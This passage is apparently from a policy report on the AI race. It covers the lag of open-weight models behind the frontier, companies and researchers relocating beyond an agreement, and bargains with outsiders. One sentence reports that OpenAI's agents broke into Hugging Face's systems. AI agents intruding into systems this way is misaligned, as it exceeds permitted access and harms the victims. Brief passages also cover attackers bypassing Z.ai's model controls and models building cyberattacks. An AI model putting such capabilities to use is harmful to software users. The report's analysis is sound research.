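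In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. A joint project that hurries because it fears an outsider might therefore frighten that outsider into attacking, which would be worse than racing.

Some teams paused development before the most advanced systems existed, and games often went better when they did. But no team that had such a system delayed deploying it because of an immediate safety concern, even though the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game.

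These results are weak evidence of how often real governments would cheat. The game is about a race, its rules reward teams for winning, and the facilitator offers them the chance to break an agreement. A game lasts less than five hours on average, so players face no long-term consequences. The games also always include a rival, so they cannot test whether people would invent one.

The study has weaknesses. The facilitators helped design the game and write the paper, they filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and they describe most patterns as "common" or "usual" without counting them. Most players came from Europe or North America and belonged to groups already interested in AI.

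The refusal to delay is more striking because many of the players knew about the risks and some worked on them. But they were playing characters who wanted to win, and a disaster in the game harmed no real people.

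## Open-weight developers as a floor under the frontier

The directors of a joint project can find out how capable open-weight models are by downloading and testing them. These models put a floor under the frontier, a level of capability that anyone with enough hardware can have, whatever the project decides. The floor may stop rising, but it is unlikely to fall, because developers cannot recall weights they have published, and people can copy them to private machines that nobody monitors.

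The height of the floor depends on the hardware a person has. Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up about 1,100 gigabytes, which fits within the 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory that MIRI's amended draft agreement would allow at an unregistered site. Even under this draft, one of the strictest treaties written so far, a company with half a million dollars could own the equipment to run one of the best open-weight models. The floor is lower for people with a single consumer graphics card. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the models that fit on such cards trailed the frontier by a year or less as of August 2025.

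### How far the floor is below the frontier

The usual measure of how far open-weight models trail closed ones is how long ago the best closed models were only as good as the best open-weight model is now. For each day in a period, Epoch AI takes the open-weight model with the highest score on its capability index, finds the most recent day on which the leading model was not significantly better, and counts the days since. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January 1 to May 28, 2026, and had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

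The "not significantly better" criterion makes this a generous measure. Epoch AI resamples the test results many times and recalculates the scores, and an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. If the model had to score higher outright, the average lag would be six months.

A four-month lag does not mean that open developers will reach today's frontier in four months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) warns against confusing the lag at a given level with the distance to the best available model. Epoch AI puts that distance at 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. An open developer improving at OpenAI's pace would need about eight and a half months to reach today's frontier.

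The choice of tests matters even more. In April, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. On nine tests that CAISI chose in advance, two of which were not public, it was about eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a well-known set of mathematics problems, compared with 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving public scores.

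*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It put the lag in 2025 at six to ten months.

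AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Within months, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 came close. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's figures roughly agree. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), published in October, finds GLM-5.3 comparable to the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier, in March or April.

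In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one popular index and found that the gap would disappear on December 3, 2026. He did not believe this projection because the average lag over 18 separate tests had stayed just under five months for the whole period. On December 3, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on a related index designed for comparisons over time. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day every day after that. Measuring the lag on a release day therefore makes open developers look closer to the frontier than they usually are, and an average over several months is a better basis for planning.

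These measurements put the best open-weight models about three to eight months behind the best public models, with longer lags on private tests. They all leave out unreleased models. If a joint project had held its best model back for six months, open-weight models would be six months further behind it than any public comparison suggests.

### Who sets the floor

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, though Ergo has brought an American company closer. The table draws on Raschka, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and the evaluations above.

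| Developer | Country | Recent open-weight model | Recent decisions about publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Published the weights on November 4 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | Delayed the weights for security work, then published them |
| DeepSeek | China | V4 Pro | Published it in April |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8-27B | Sells access to the larger Qwen 4 but keeps its weights private |
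| Amazon | United States | Ergo | Published the weights on December 1 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | United States | Inkling 2 Mini | Published a small model in late 2026 |
| Google | United States | Gemma 4 | Has released no new Gemma series since April |

Z.ai has explained its reasoning more openly than most. In August it said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Anthropic's simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past those controls between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The episode suggests that when Z.ai considers a capability dangerous, it may delay publication by weeks but still publish.

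Commercial interest could do more to slow the publication of model weights. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. A developer loses more revenue by giving away a model like that, and Alibaba has already kept its largest one private. A company that stops publishing no longer raises the floor for others, but it still competes and can catch up with the frontier as quickly as before.

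All seven developers are in the United States or China. An agreement between those two governments could therefore keep the floor from rising quickly, at least until a developer in another country took over. An allied project without China could stop Amazon from publishing weights, but it could not stop Moonshot.

### Whether a published model adds to race pressure

Criminals who download Kimi K3.1 Pro are not racing the project, though Moonshot, the model's developer, may be. As with other misuse, the harm these criminals cause counts as race pressure only to the extent that an earlier launch would prevent it.

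Software security is the clearest case where withholding a stronger model might do harm. Programmers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A stronger model might have found the flaws earlier, so a project that withheld one would leave users exposed for longer.

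However, the project could use the model for defense without launching it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before criminals had anything comparable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misuse of open-weight models does 0.5 points of harm a month on the delay rule's scale. If a full launch would prevent a fifth of this harm beyond what limited access prevents, the pressure to launch is 0.1 points a month, compared with the 1 point that a month of safety work saves in the earlier example.

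The lag gives defenders little time to prepare, and they may not use all of it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialize. Disclosures can come from defenders as well as attackers, and he thinks software patching has accelerated, so the wave does not measure what open-weight models have done.

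### How much training published weights save

Open-weight models add to race pressure mainly by shortening the time outsiders need to catch up. If, six months from now, someone publishes a model as good as the project's current one, the outsider with 1/400 of the project's compute can use it immediately, without the training run and the 5.5 years it might otherwise need. As long as developers keep publishing models near the frontier, almost every outsider with enough chips to run them can use a model that is at most a few months behind.

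Published weights save a large covert program little training time, but they can save a small one years. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, half a million H100-equivalents, the number in Plan A's covert program, could do that in about four hours. A hidden site with 10,000 of them would need eight or nine days. The largest Russian machine of 2021 would need about five and a half months, and a cluster of 16 H100s would need more than 14 years.

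These times understate how much a published model helps a large program, because they cover only a final training run in which everything works. The program would otherwise also need training data, experiments and staff who know how to avoid failed runs. A published model lets it skip most of this and start with post-training, in which developers teach a finished base model to reason, write code or use tools.

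Post-training can improve a model a lot. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai used the same base model for GLM-5.3 as for GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to post-training. The company announced GLM-5.3 two months after releasing GLM-5.2. Since the GLM-5.2 weights were public under a license that lets anyone modify them, another developer could have tried the same approach. That developer would have needed Z.ai's skill and training tasks, and Z.ai's statement does not give the amount of compute used.

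A program that downloads the best open-weight models still has to close the gap to the withheld capability itself or wait for the next release. Open-weight models would be much more dangerous if they could do AI research as well as top human experts. Publishing even one such model would let every covert program skip most of the delay that Plan A relies on, without stealing anything.

### Whether the floor would rise without models to copy

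Open developers might make slower progress if a joint project stopped releasing models they could distill. Training compute roughly indicates how much they learn from others. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index less than six months after GPT-5 came out, with about an eleventh of the training compute. Algorithmic progress, usually estimated at three- to sixfold a year, would account for a factor of about two. Distillation and other borrowed knowledge may explain much of the rest, though Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

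Two assessments of Kimi K3, which Moonshot introduced in July, suggest that it was trained partly on other models' answers, a practice called distillation. The blog review *On Kimi K3* calls the model "somewhat distilled" and judges that Moonshot is closer to the frontier in post-training than in pre-training, the long first stage that creates the base model. One would expect that pattern from distillation. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 could not complete the hardest stages of a test of software attacks. CAISI warns that its estimate of the model's overall hacking ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because the test is a single set of 41 tasks.

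But open developers can distill general skills from a model and then surpass it in one area by training on their own tasks. In April, a White House memorandum claimed that models made by unauthorized distillation do not match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true and cites the cybersecurity skills of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, as a counterexample.

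The floor would therefore probably keep rising, but more slowly. The Institute for Progress estimates that China would be about 13 months behind without distillation, which gives some idea of the difference. The slowdown would not be immediate, because open developers could keep learning from models already on the market and from one another's publications.

### If a project paused today

Suppose a joint project had taken over the best closed models on December 3 and stopped improving them, while open developers carried on. On the index that Raschka used, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, and the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. If open developers covered those 31 points as quickly as the frontier had, one of them would match the project in early March. If the true lag were eight months, as CAISI found for DeepSeek, one would match it in early August. Either way, the project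 would have time for a few months of testing, but not for a year of new safety research.

The project could gain more time if the open developers lost their chips. The next table assumes that their lag comes entirely from effective compute. This normally grows 12-fold a year, because the amount of computing grows fourfold and better methods make it three times as effective.

| What happens to open developers | Catch-up time if they are 4 months behind | If they are 8 months behind |
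|---|---|---|
| Their training compute keeps growing | 4 months | 8 months |
| Their training compute stops growing | 9 months | 18 months |
| They lose nine-tenths of it and cannot replace it | 2.8 years | 3.6 years |
| They also improve their methods half as fast | 5.7 years | 7.2 years |

Even a complete freeze on new chips would only about double the time. To gain several years, the project would have to take away most of the chips that open developers already use. It could take them from American companies, but Chinese developers use domestic and smuggled chips as well as rented ones.

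The United States has begun to cut off China's access to rented chips by tightening the rules on leasing foreign data centers to Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware. The article reports that Z.ai has allegedly delayed its releases as a result, and that stronger defenses against distillation are causing trouble for DeepSeek. It estimates that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six. The loss of rented chips could hardly explain all of that increase. Rented chips make up little more than a fifth of China's computing capacity, by the Institute for Progress's figures, and losing a fifth sets a developer back by only about five weeks of normal growth. A company that trained mainly on rented chips would lose far more, and the stronger defenses against distillation might account for some of the remaining increase.

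Taking away outsiders' chips also does not lower the existing floor. They could keep improving Kimi K3.1 Pro by post-training, perhaps for months or years, with far fewer chips than were needed to create the model.

### The case that openness reduces racing

Supporters of open-weight models argue that these models remove some of the reasons for a race. A country that fears dependence on foreign suppliers can run a published model on its own machines. As AISI points out, the developer cannot then see the country's data, change the model or withdraw it. In Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects that publishing Kimi K3's weights will increase the "sovereign intelligence" available to anyone who can run it, though he also expects unknown dangers. Bridge powers with access to such a model have less need for a frontier project of their own.

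Openness also makes winning less valuable. If everyone can get a rival's discovery within six months, a state loses less by coming second, and a developer gains less by keeping a shortcut secret. In the earlier example, a rival's success was a third as bad as a catastrophe, which made D 0.6. If shared access halved that harm, D would fall to 0.5 and, with h at 4 percent a month, the pressure would fall from 1.6 points to 1.2.

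That benefit disappears if publication also brings rivals closer. With D at 0.5, the pressure returns to 1.6 points once h reaches about 5.3 percent a month. The argument for openness is therefore strongest for capabilities that states mainly want to use, such as coding or translation, where a published model satisfies much of the demand. It fails for a system that could automate AI research, because a few months' lead might be decisive and publication would give every outsider the same head start.

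Another argument is that defenders need open-weight models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts such models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a safety researcher quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Delangue's business depends on open-weight models, but his example shows that a defender can benefit from one in an emergency. It does not show that defenders usually benefit more than attackers.

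AISI adds that some safety research requires access to a model's weights. A joint project could give outside researchers that access by publishing its older models. Publishing a model that is weaker than the floor in every important respect should do little to help outsiders catch up, because they can already download a better one.

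## Moving companies and researchers beyond an agreement's reach

A published model reaches every country at once, but most frontier work is still done by companies and researchers whom some government can regulate. If that government joins an exclusive project and bans their work, they may move to a state that has not signed the agreement. The effect on the project depends on what they can take with them.

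### What can move

A company can change its legal seat in weeks and send its money abroad in a day. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second business connection, and it fits on a pocket-sized drive. A research team could settle in a new country within months, though its members would need visas and housing, and often have families who would rather stay.

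Chip factories and power plants hardly move. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in April 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, with the American government's support. A haven would have to buy the same specialized machines from suppliers in states that may have signed the agreement.

The valuable part of a data center, its chips, is portable. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips weighs about 1.4 tonnes and has roughly the computing power of 180 H100s, so seven or eight large cargo planes could carry the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. The chips would draw about 100 megawatts, which many small countries could supply. An owner who expected a ban could fly a large cluster abroad, unless governments had already stopped such exports.

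The next table shows how much the chips matter. It assumes a skilled team that keeps up with new methods and trains for 100 days at the speed assumed earlier. The times show how long the team would need to match today's largest training run, estimated above at 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Chips the team has (H100-equivalents) | If methods improve threefold a year | If methods improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
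| 1,000 | 5.5 years | 3.4 years |
| 10,000 | 3.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 100,000 | 16 months | 10 months |

A company that moves its headquarters, staff and models but leaves its chips behind will operate at a smaller scale and trail the leading developers. It can use its current model immediately and improve it by post-training, but its next generation will be years late. The move creates a new frontier developer only if the team brings roughly 100,000 chips or more, or joins a state that already has them, as a Gulf state might. The estimated delay is optimistic for the team, because a ban would leave fewer people elsewhere finding methods it could copy.

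### How China undid Manus's move

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. According to The Standard's *China blocks US$2 billion foreign acquisition of AI startup Manus*, the company does not train its own models and runs its agent on Western ones. It therefore had no large computing cluster to leave behind when it moved.

Reuters' *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* describes how quickly Manus left China. In May 2025 the company raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American investor. In July it closed its Chinese offices and laid off dozens of people, then moved to Singapore without asking Chinese regulators. Meta bought it in December for more than $2 billion.

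In March 2026, Chinese regulators summoned two of Manus's founders to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country. On April 27, China's economic planning agency ordered the parties to undo the company's sale to Meta. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* points out that, on paper, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains that Chinese regulators look at the substance of a business. Manus had developed its technology largely in China, with a Chinese team and data connected to China, so moving to Singapore did not put it beyond their reach. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, infers the regulators' reasons from Chinese law and the circumstances of the deal.

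Reuters reported at the time that it was unclear how China could enforce the order, but Meta complied. By early June, Meta had cut off Manus's staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Manus became independent again on September 1. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reports that Tencent and other earlier shareholders bought it back for $2 billion. Within weeks, Manus was hiring people to build products for the Chinese market, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*.

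China probably succeeded because it had leverage over both Manus and Meta. Manus's founders were in China, and Meta had earned about a tenth of its 2024 revenue from Chinese advertisers. Singapore did not resist. According to Caixin, its position is that Manus had broken no local law and that the government respects other countries' security concerns. China would have found it much harder to recall a team that stayed out of the country, found a buyer with no business there and had a host government willing to resist.

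Ben Chester Cheong, a lecturer in Singapore quoted by The Standard, does not expect Chinese companies to stop relocating, but he thinks they may have to show that their management, research, data and intellectual property have really moved too. Such a move would be slow and conspicuous for a frontier developer.

### Threats to leave Europe and California

AI companies have threatened to leave a jurisdiction more often than they have left one. In May 2023, Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then a draft. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave, and it opened an office in Dublin soon after. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold a new model that handles images as well as text from the EU, but it kept its business there.

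In August 2024, OpenAI warned that a proposed California safety law, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco. Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021, after a dispute over pandemic closures, but it kept its car factory in California and later opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto.

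AI companies would have gained little by leaving. The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and the Californian bill's sponsor said it would cover any developer doing business in the state. To escape either measure, a company would have had to give up customers. However, both measures let companies continue their main work, which a ban on frontier training would stop. The companies' empty threats to leave are therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to an exclusive project.

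Companies relocate readily when the move only requires paperwork. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals shifted 36 percent of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015. The companies moved few of their factories there. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40 percent of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage, although their citizens own very little of it and a company in Virginia runs the Liberian registry.

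Governments have found ways to regulate these companies without the havens' help. European ports inspect foreign ships and can detain unsafe ones, whatever flag they fly. Under a 2021 minimum-tax agreement, if a haven taxes a large company's profits at less than 15 percent, other countries may collect the difference. Ports and customers are much harder to relocate than a legal seat. A joint project could likewise base its rules on where the chips are.

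### Where researchers work and how readily they move

Most researchers already working at good American institutions have stayed, though researchers may be more mobile than data centers. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, started with 675 researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Of these, 100 were of Chinese origin and worked in the United States. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to China and 3 were elsewhere. About 2.3 percent left per year, during a period of visa trouble, travel restrictions and espionage prosecutions.

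Even a low rate of departure can matter. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who went to China, founded Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, in 2023. More recently, Yao Shunyu, a leading OpenAI researcher, went to Tencent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

The Hoover Institution's June 2026 study of DeepSeek seems to show much more movement. Among the 356 people who wrote the company's seven main papers, 70.3 percent of those who had worked in more than one country ended up in China. But a high share was almost inevitable because the study covers only people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, and it cannot show how likely a researcher in America is to leave. More usefully, it found that 145 of the 271 authors with known affiliations had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. China could therefore keep building frontier models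 even if nobody came back.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. The United States still has more of them than any other country. At one leading conference this year, American institutions accounted for about 32 percent of the papers, while mainland China and Hong Kong together had more than half, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). An allied project would start with most of the world's chips but a much smaller share of its researchers.

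China has begun to restrict foreign travel by people who work in AI. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States. By May 2026 it required leading staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get permission before going abroad, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Hindustan Times' *Spouses, children of key Chinese AI talent will need permission to travel* reports that the government has since extended the rule to the families of key executives. Both articles rely on Bloomberg's anonymous sources.

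Other restrictions are public. Since September 15, the Chinese government has been able to impose exit bans on people it considers a danger to "industrial or technological security", according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Citizens who break the law abroad can be barred from leaving the country for six months to three years after they return.

These measures work only on people who are in China or plan to go back. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* suggests that they could discourage researchers abroad from returning and make others leave before their names go on the list. Members of a joint project would face the same problem if they copied the policy. They would have to restrict travel before they announced the ban, and many democracies would find it hard to stop people who had committed no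 crime from leaving.

### What Khan took to Pakistan and Libya

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, is the standard example of how much technical information one person can take to another country. From 1972 to 1975 he worked for a Dutch firm that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium, and he went home with centrifuge designs and the names of the parts suppliers. It then took Pakistan about a decade and a great deal of money to become able to make a bomb.

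From the 1980s, Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also got a weapon design, but it had few engineers who could use what it had bought. It still had no working enrichment plant when Western governments intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts in October 2003, and it gave up its nuclear weapons program two months later.

The same knowledge helped Pakistan build a bomb but did little for Libya, which lacked the people and industry to use it. An AI researcher who defects would similarly be worth more to a state that already has chips. Khan's list of suppliers was valuable because many ordinary companies made centrifuge parts. Few companies make advanced AI chips, and a haven would already know which ones.

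### Paying researchers to stay

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, thousands of its weapons scientists received little or no pay, and Western governments feared that Iran or North Korea would hire them. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to found a science center in Moscow that began funding civilian research in 1994 and eventually supported tens of thousands of people.

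Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that about 20 percent would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria, and that those with Western grants were less willing. The grants may have caused this difference, but scientists who already preferred the West may also have been more likely to get them. Such programs did not always reach the weapons scientists they were meant for. In 2007, American government auditors examined 97 projects in a similar program and found that more than half of the scientists it paid had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction.

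Keeping AI researchers at home would cost far more per person than keeping Russian physicists did in the 1990s, when a few hundred dollars a month could be enough. Meta has reportedly offered AI researchers bonuses of $100 million. But few people would need such sums, because a ban would also remove the employers who offer them. A project that paid 7,000 researchers an average of $1 million a year to do permitted work would spend $7 billion a year, less than 1 percent of what the largest American technology companies are spending this year.

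### Whether a ban would create defectors

An exclusive project would make some work that is now lawful a crime. Some of the people affected would take jobs in the project, and others would move to narrow AI or leave the field. A few might be angry or ambitious enough to continue abroad, and they would know the methods the project most wanted to protect. By this argument, banning outside work would create competitors who would otherwise have stayed under the laws of the project's members.

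A rough calculation suggests enough researchers would move abroad to staff a rival project. Suppose 10,000 people matter for frontier research, near the middle of the range Scher considers plausible, and the joint project hires 3,000. If the other 7,000 left at the rate Sheehan and Zhuang observed, about 900 would be abroad after six years. That is more than twice the number of people who wrote DeepSeek's main papers. The rate could be higher under a ban because these researchers would have lost their work, or lower because they would risk prison if they came back.

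One counterargument is that a haven without chips could offer relocated researchers little, because they could still find new ideas but could not test them at full scale. Scher expects such researchers to progress slowly, or to depend on discovering a completely new approach. They might try to rent a large cluster in a country that obeys the agreement, so Scher suggests that inspectors check the training code on these clusters for unfamiliar methods, which would reveal the results of forbidden research.

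The reply is convincing if the defectors go to a small country with few chips. It is weaker if the project excludes China, because China has chips and experienced developers, and researchers from allied countries could take jobs there. By the earlier arithmetic, though, China's shortage of compute could still account for most of its lag, so the newcomers might save it only a few months.

Defectors could also do harm without building anything themselves. A haven with no data centers could still let them publish their discoveries, and covert programs with plenty of chips but few researchers would benefit most.

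Moving researchers beyond an agreement's reach would matter less once AI models could do most of the research. A defector with a stolen copy of such a model and access to 100,000 chips would then be more dangerous than 900 defectors without them.

### What a haven would need

To host a new frontier developer, a state would need at least 100,000 modern chips under its physical control, the electricity to run them and a supply of replacements. It would also need several hundred experienced researchers, with their families, and a way to protect them from arrest or kidnapping abroad.

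An AI haven would have to pay for all this with little revenue from customers, since members of the project could ban its models from their markets. A ship registry earns fees because its ships can still use other countries' ports, but a haven might have no such income. It would also bear some of the risk of an accident.

The host country's government would also have to withstand pressure from the project's members until training finished. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head, according to Stanford HAI. But both depend heavily on trade with likely members, and Singapore did not defend Manus. North Korea has less trade to lose, but few researchers would want to move their families there.

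## Admitting, paying, restricting and threatening outsiders

Besides hurrying, the members of a joint project that fears an outsider can admit the outsider, pay it not to build, keep chips from it or threaten it. Each of these is meant to lower h, the monthly chance in the delay rule that an outsider finishes first, but each can also raise it.

### Admitting more members

Admitting a competitor gives it the same models and schedule as the other members, and brings whatever it controls into the project. Belfield argues that the United States needs its allies' chip factories, researchers and cheap electricity, and that allies it excluded might combine these in a project of their own. He doubts they would do so, because the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China, but even the attempt would slow an American project. The project therefore gains most from admitting states that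 supply something it cannot replace.

Besides the risk of leaks, each new member may want a vote. If 20 members each independently approve 95 percent of proposals and every decision has to be unanimous, only about 36 percent of proposals pass. The effect on safety depends on which decisions need unanimous consent. Wide membership makes the project more careful if the rule applies to launching a model, but if it applies to pausing, one impatient member can block a pause.

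Belfield expects the American government to avoid gridlock by making decisions itself after consulting its partners, who could complain or leave. In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues want nearly every state to join but give control to an Executive Council that at first contains only the United States and China. A council of two can act faster than one of twenty, but it must agree unanimously before inspectors make a surprise visit, so either government could block an inspection of its own sites.

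Admission backfires if a state joins to learn the project's methods and uses them in a covert program. Suppose a state has a 1 percent chance per month of finishing first if it stays outside the project, and a 4 percent chance if it joins and runs a covert program with the project's methods. If the chance that it would cheat is 10 percent, admitting it cuts its contribution to h from 1 to 0.4 percent. If that chance is 25 percent, admission gains nothing, even before counting leaks to others. Belfield considers the risk of espionage too high to admit China.

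### Paying for restraint

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the usual model for offering states benefits in return for not building their own advanced AI. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. States without the bomb objected that this would make their inferior position permanent. The final text, which the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968, also promised them help with civilian nuclear technology.

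Stafford and Trager report that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have them. They attribute this partly to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and partly to the protection some countries get from nuclear-armed allies. Civilian nuclear aid may have been risky, since some studies they cite find that states receiving it were more likely to seek weapons. One of those studies also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons program less likely.

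Their model shows when a similar bargain might hold for AI. In it, a leader and a laggard do research that yields ordinary discoveries worth money and may eventually produce a decisive system. Either can cause accidents that harm both. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a new discovery it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently. The leader loses half its income from each discovery it shares, but it is sure to finish first and faces a lower risk of accidents.

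If ordinary discoveries are so valuable that even a distant laggard would keep researching, the bargain may work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, it works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard only one discovery behind would rather try to win. If the laggard is three behind, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries to itself because it will probably win anyway.

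High stakes can make the leader more willing to share. The example assumes that the harm to a player from losing is, in each period, four times the cost of research. When Stafford and Trager reduce that harm to equal the cost of research, the leader has too little to fear from a race and will not share at any gap.

Giving a laggard money to stop its research can work less well than sharing technology with it. A laggard that takes the money and stops falls further behind every year, until it has no hope of catching up and the leader could stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would resume the race shortly before that point, while it still had a chance. The leader, foreseeing that, would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier payment, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing technology avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to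 threaten to rejoin the race.

For a joint project, giving an outsider access to a model over the internet is much like giving it cash, since the project can cut off access and the outsider learns little about building a model. Chips, methods or model weights would preserve the outsider's ability to threaten the project, but they would also help it most if it cheated. Suppose an outsider has a 3 percent chance per month of finishing first without a deal. With a deal, the chance falls to zero if it stops building, but rises to 5 percent if it secretly continues with what it received. The deal lowers the overall monthly chance only if the outsider is less than 60 percent likely to cheat.

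Open-weight models make it harder for the project to find something worth offering outsiders. An outsider that can already download a model only months behind the frontier will not give up much for one of the project's older models. The project would have to offer chips or something close to its best work.

Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive even if one side cannot observe any of the other's research. It is more likely to hold when any single discovery has a low chance of producing the decisive system, because the laggard can then expect many years of benefits. Payment might therefore keep an outsider out of the race for years but fail once the decisive system seemed close, when the project would most need time for testing.

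### Keeping chips from outsiders

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to states without certified AI regulation. To enforce it, he would begin with a registry of every advanced chip, which he thinks could rely on reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later chips might confirm their own location, or stop working unless an outside authority kept renewing a digital certificate. He argues that a state could not rely on stockpiled chips for long, because newer ones soon outclass them.

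He would use the same method on companies at home. The members would have chipmakers sell their newest chips first to the joint project, and eventually perhaps only to it, rather than ban private frontier training. Companies could buy the previous generation once the project had moved to newer chips.

Scher and colleagues, like MAGIC's proposers, want members to refuse nearly all sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to non-members, but they would let non-members rent chips in monitored data centers. Even among members, they are more cautious about sales of the machines than of chips, because a state could join, use the machines to build up a chip industry and then leave.

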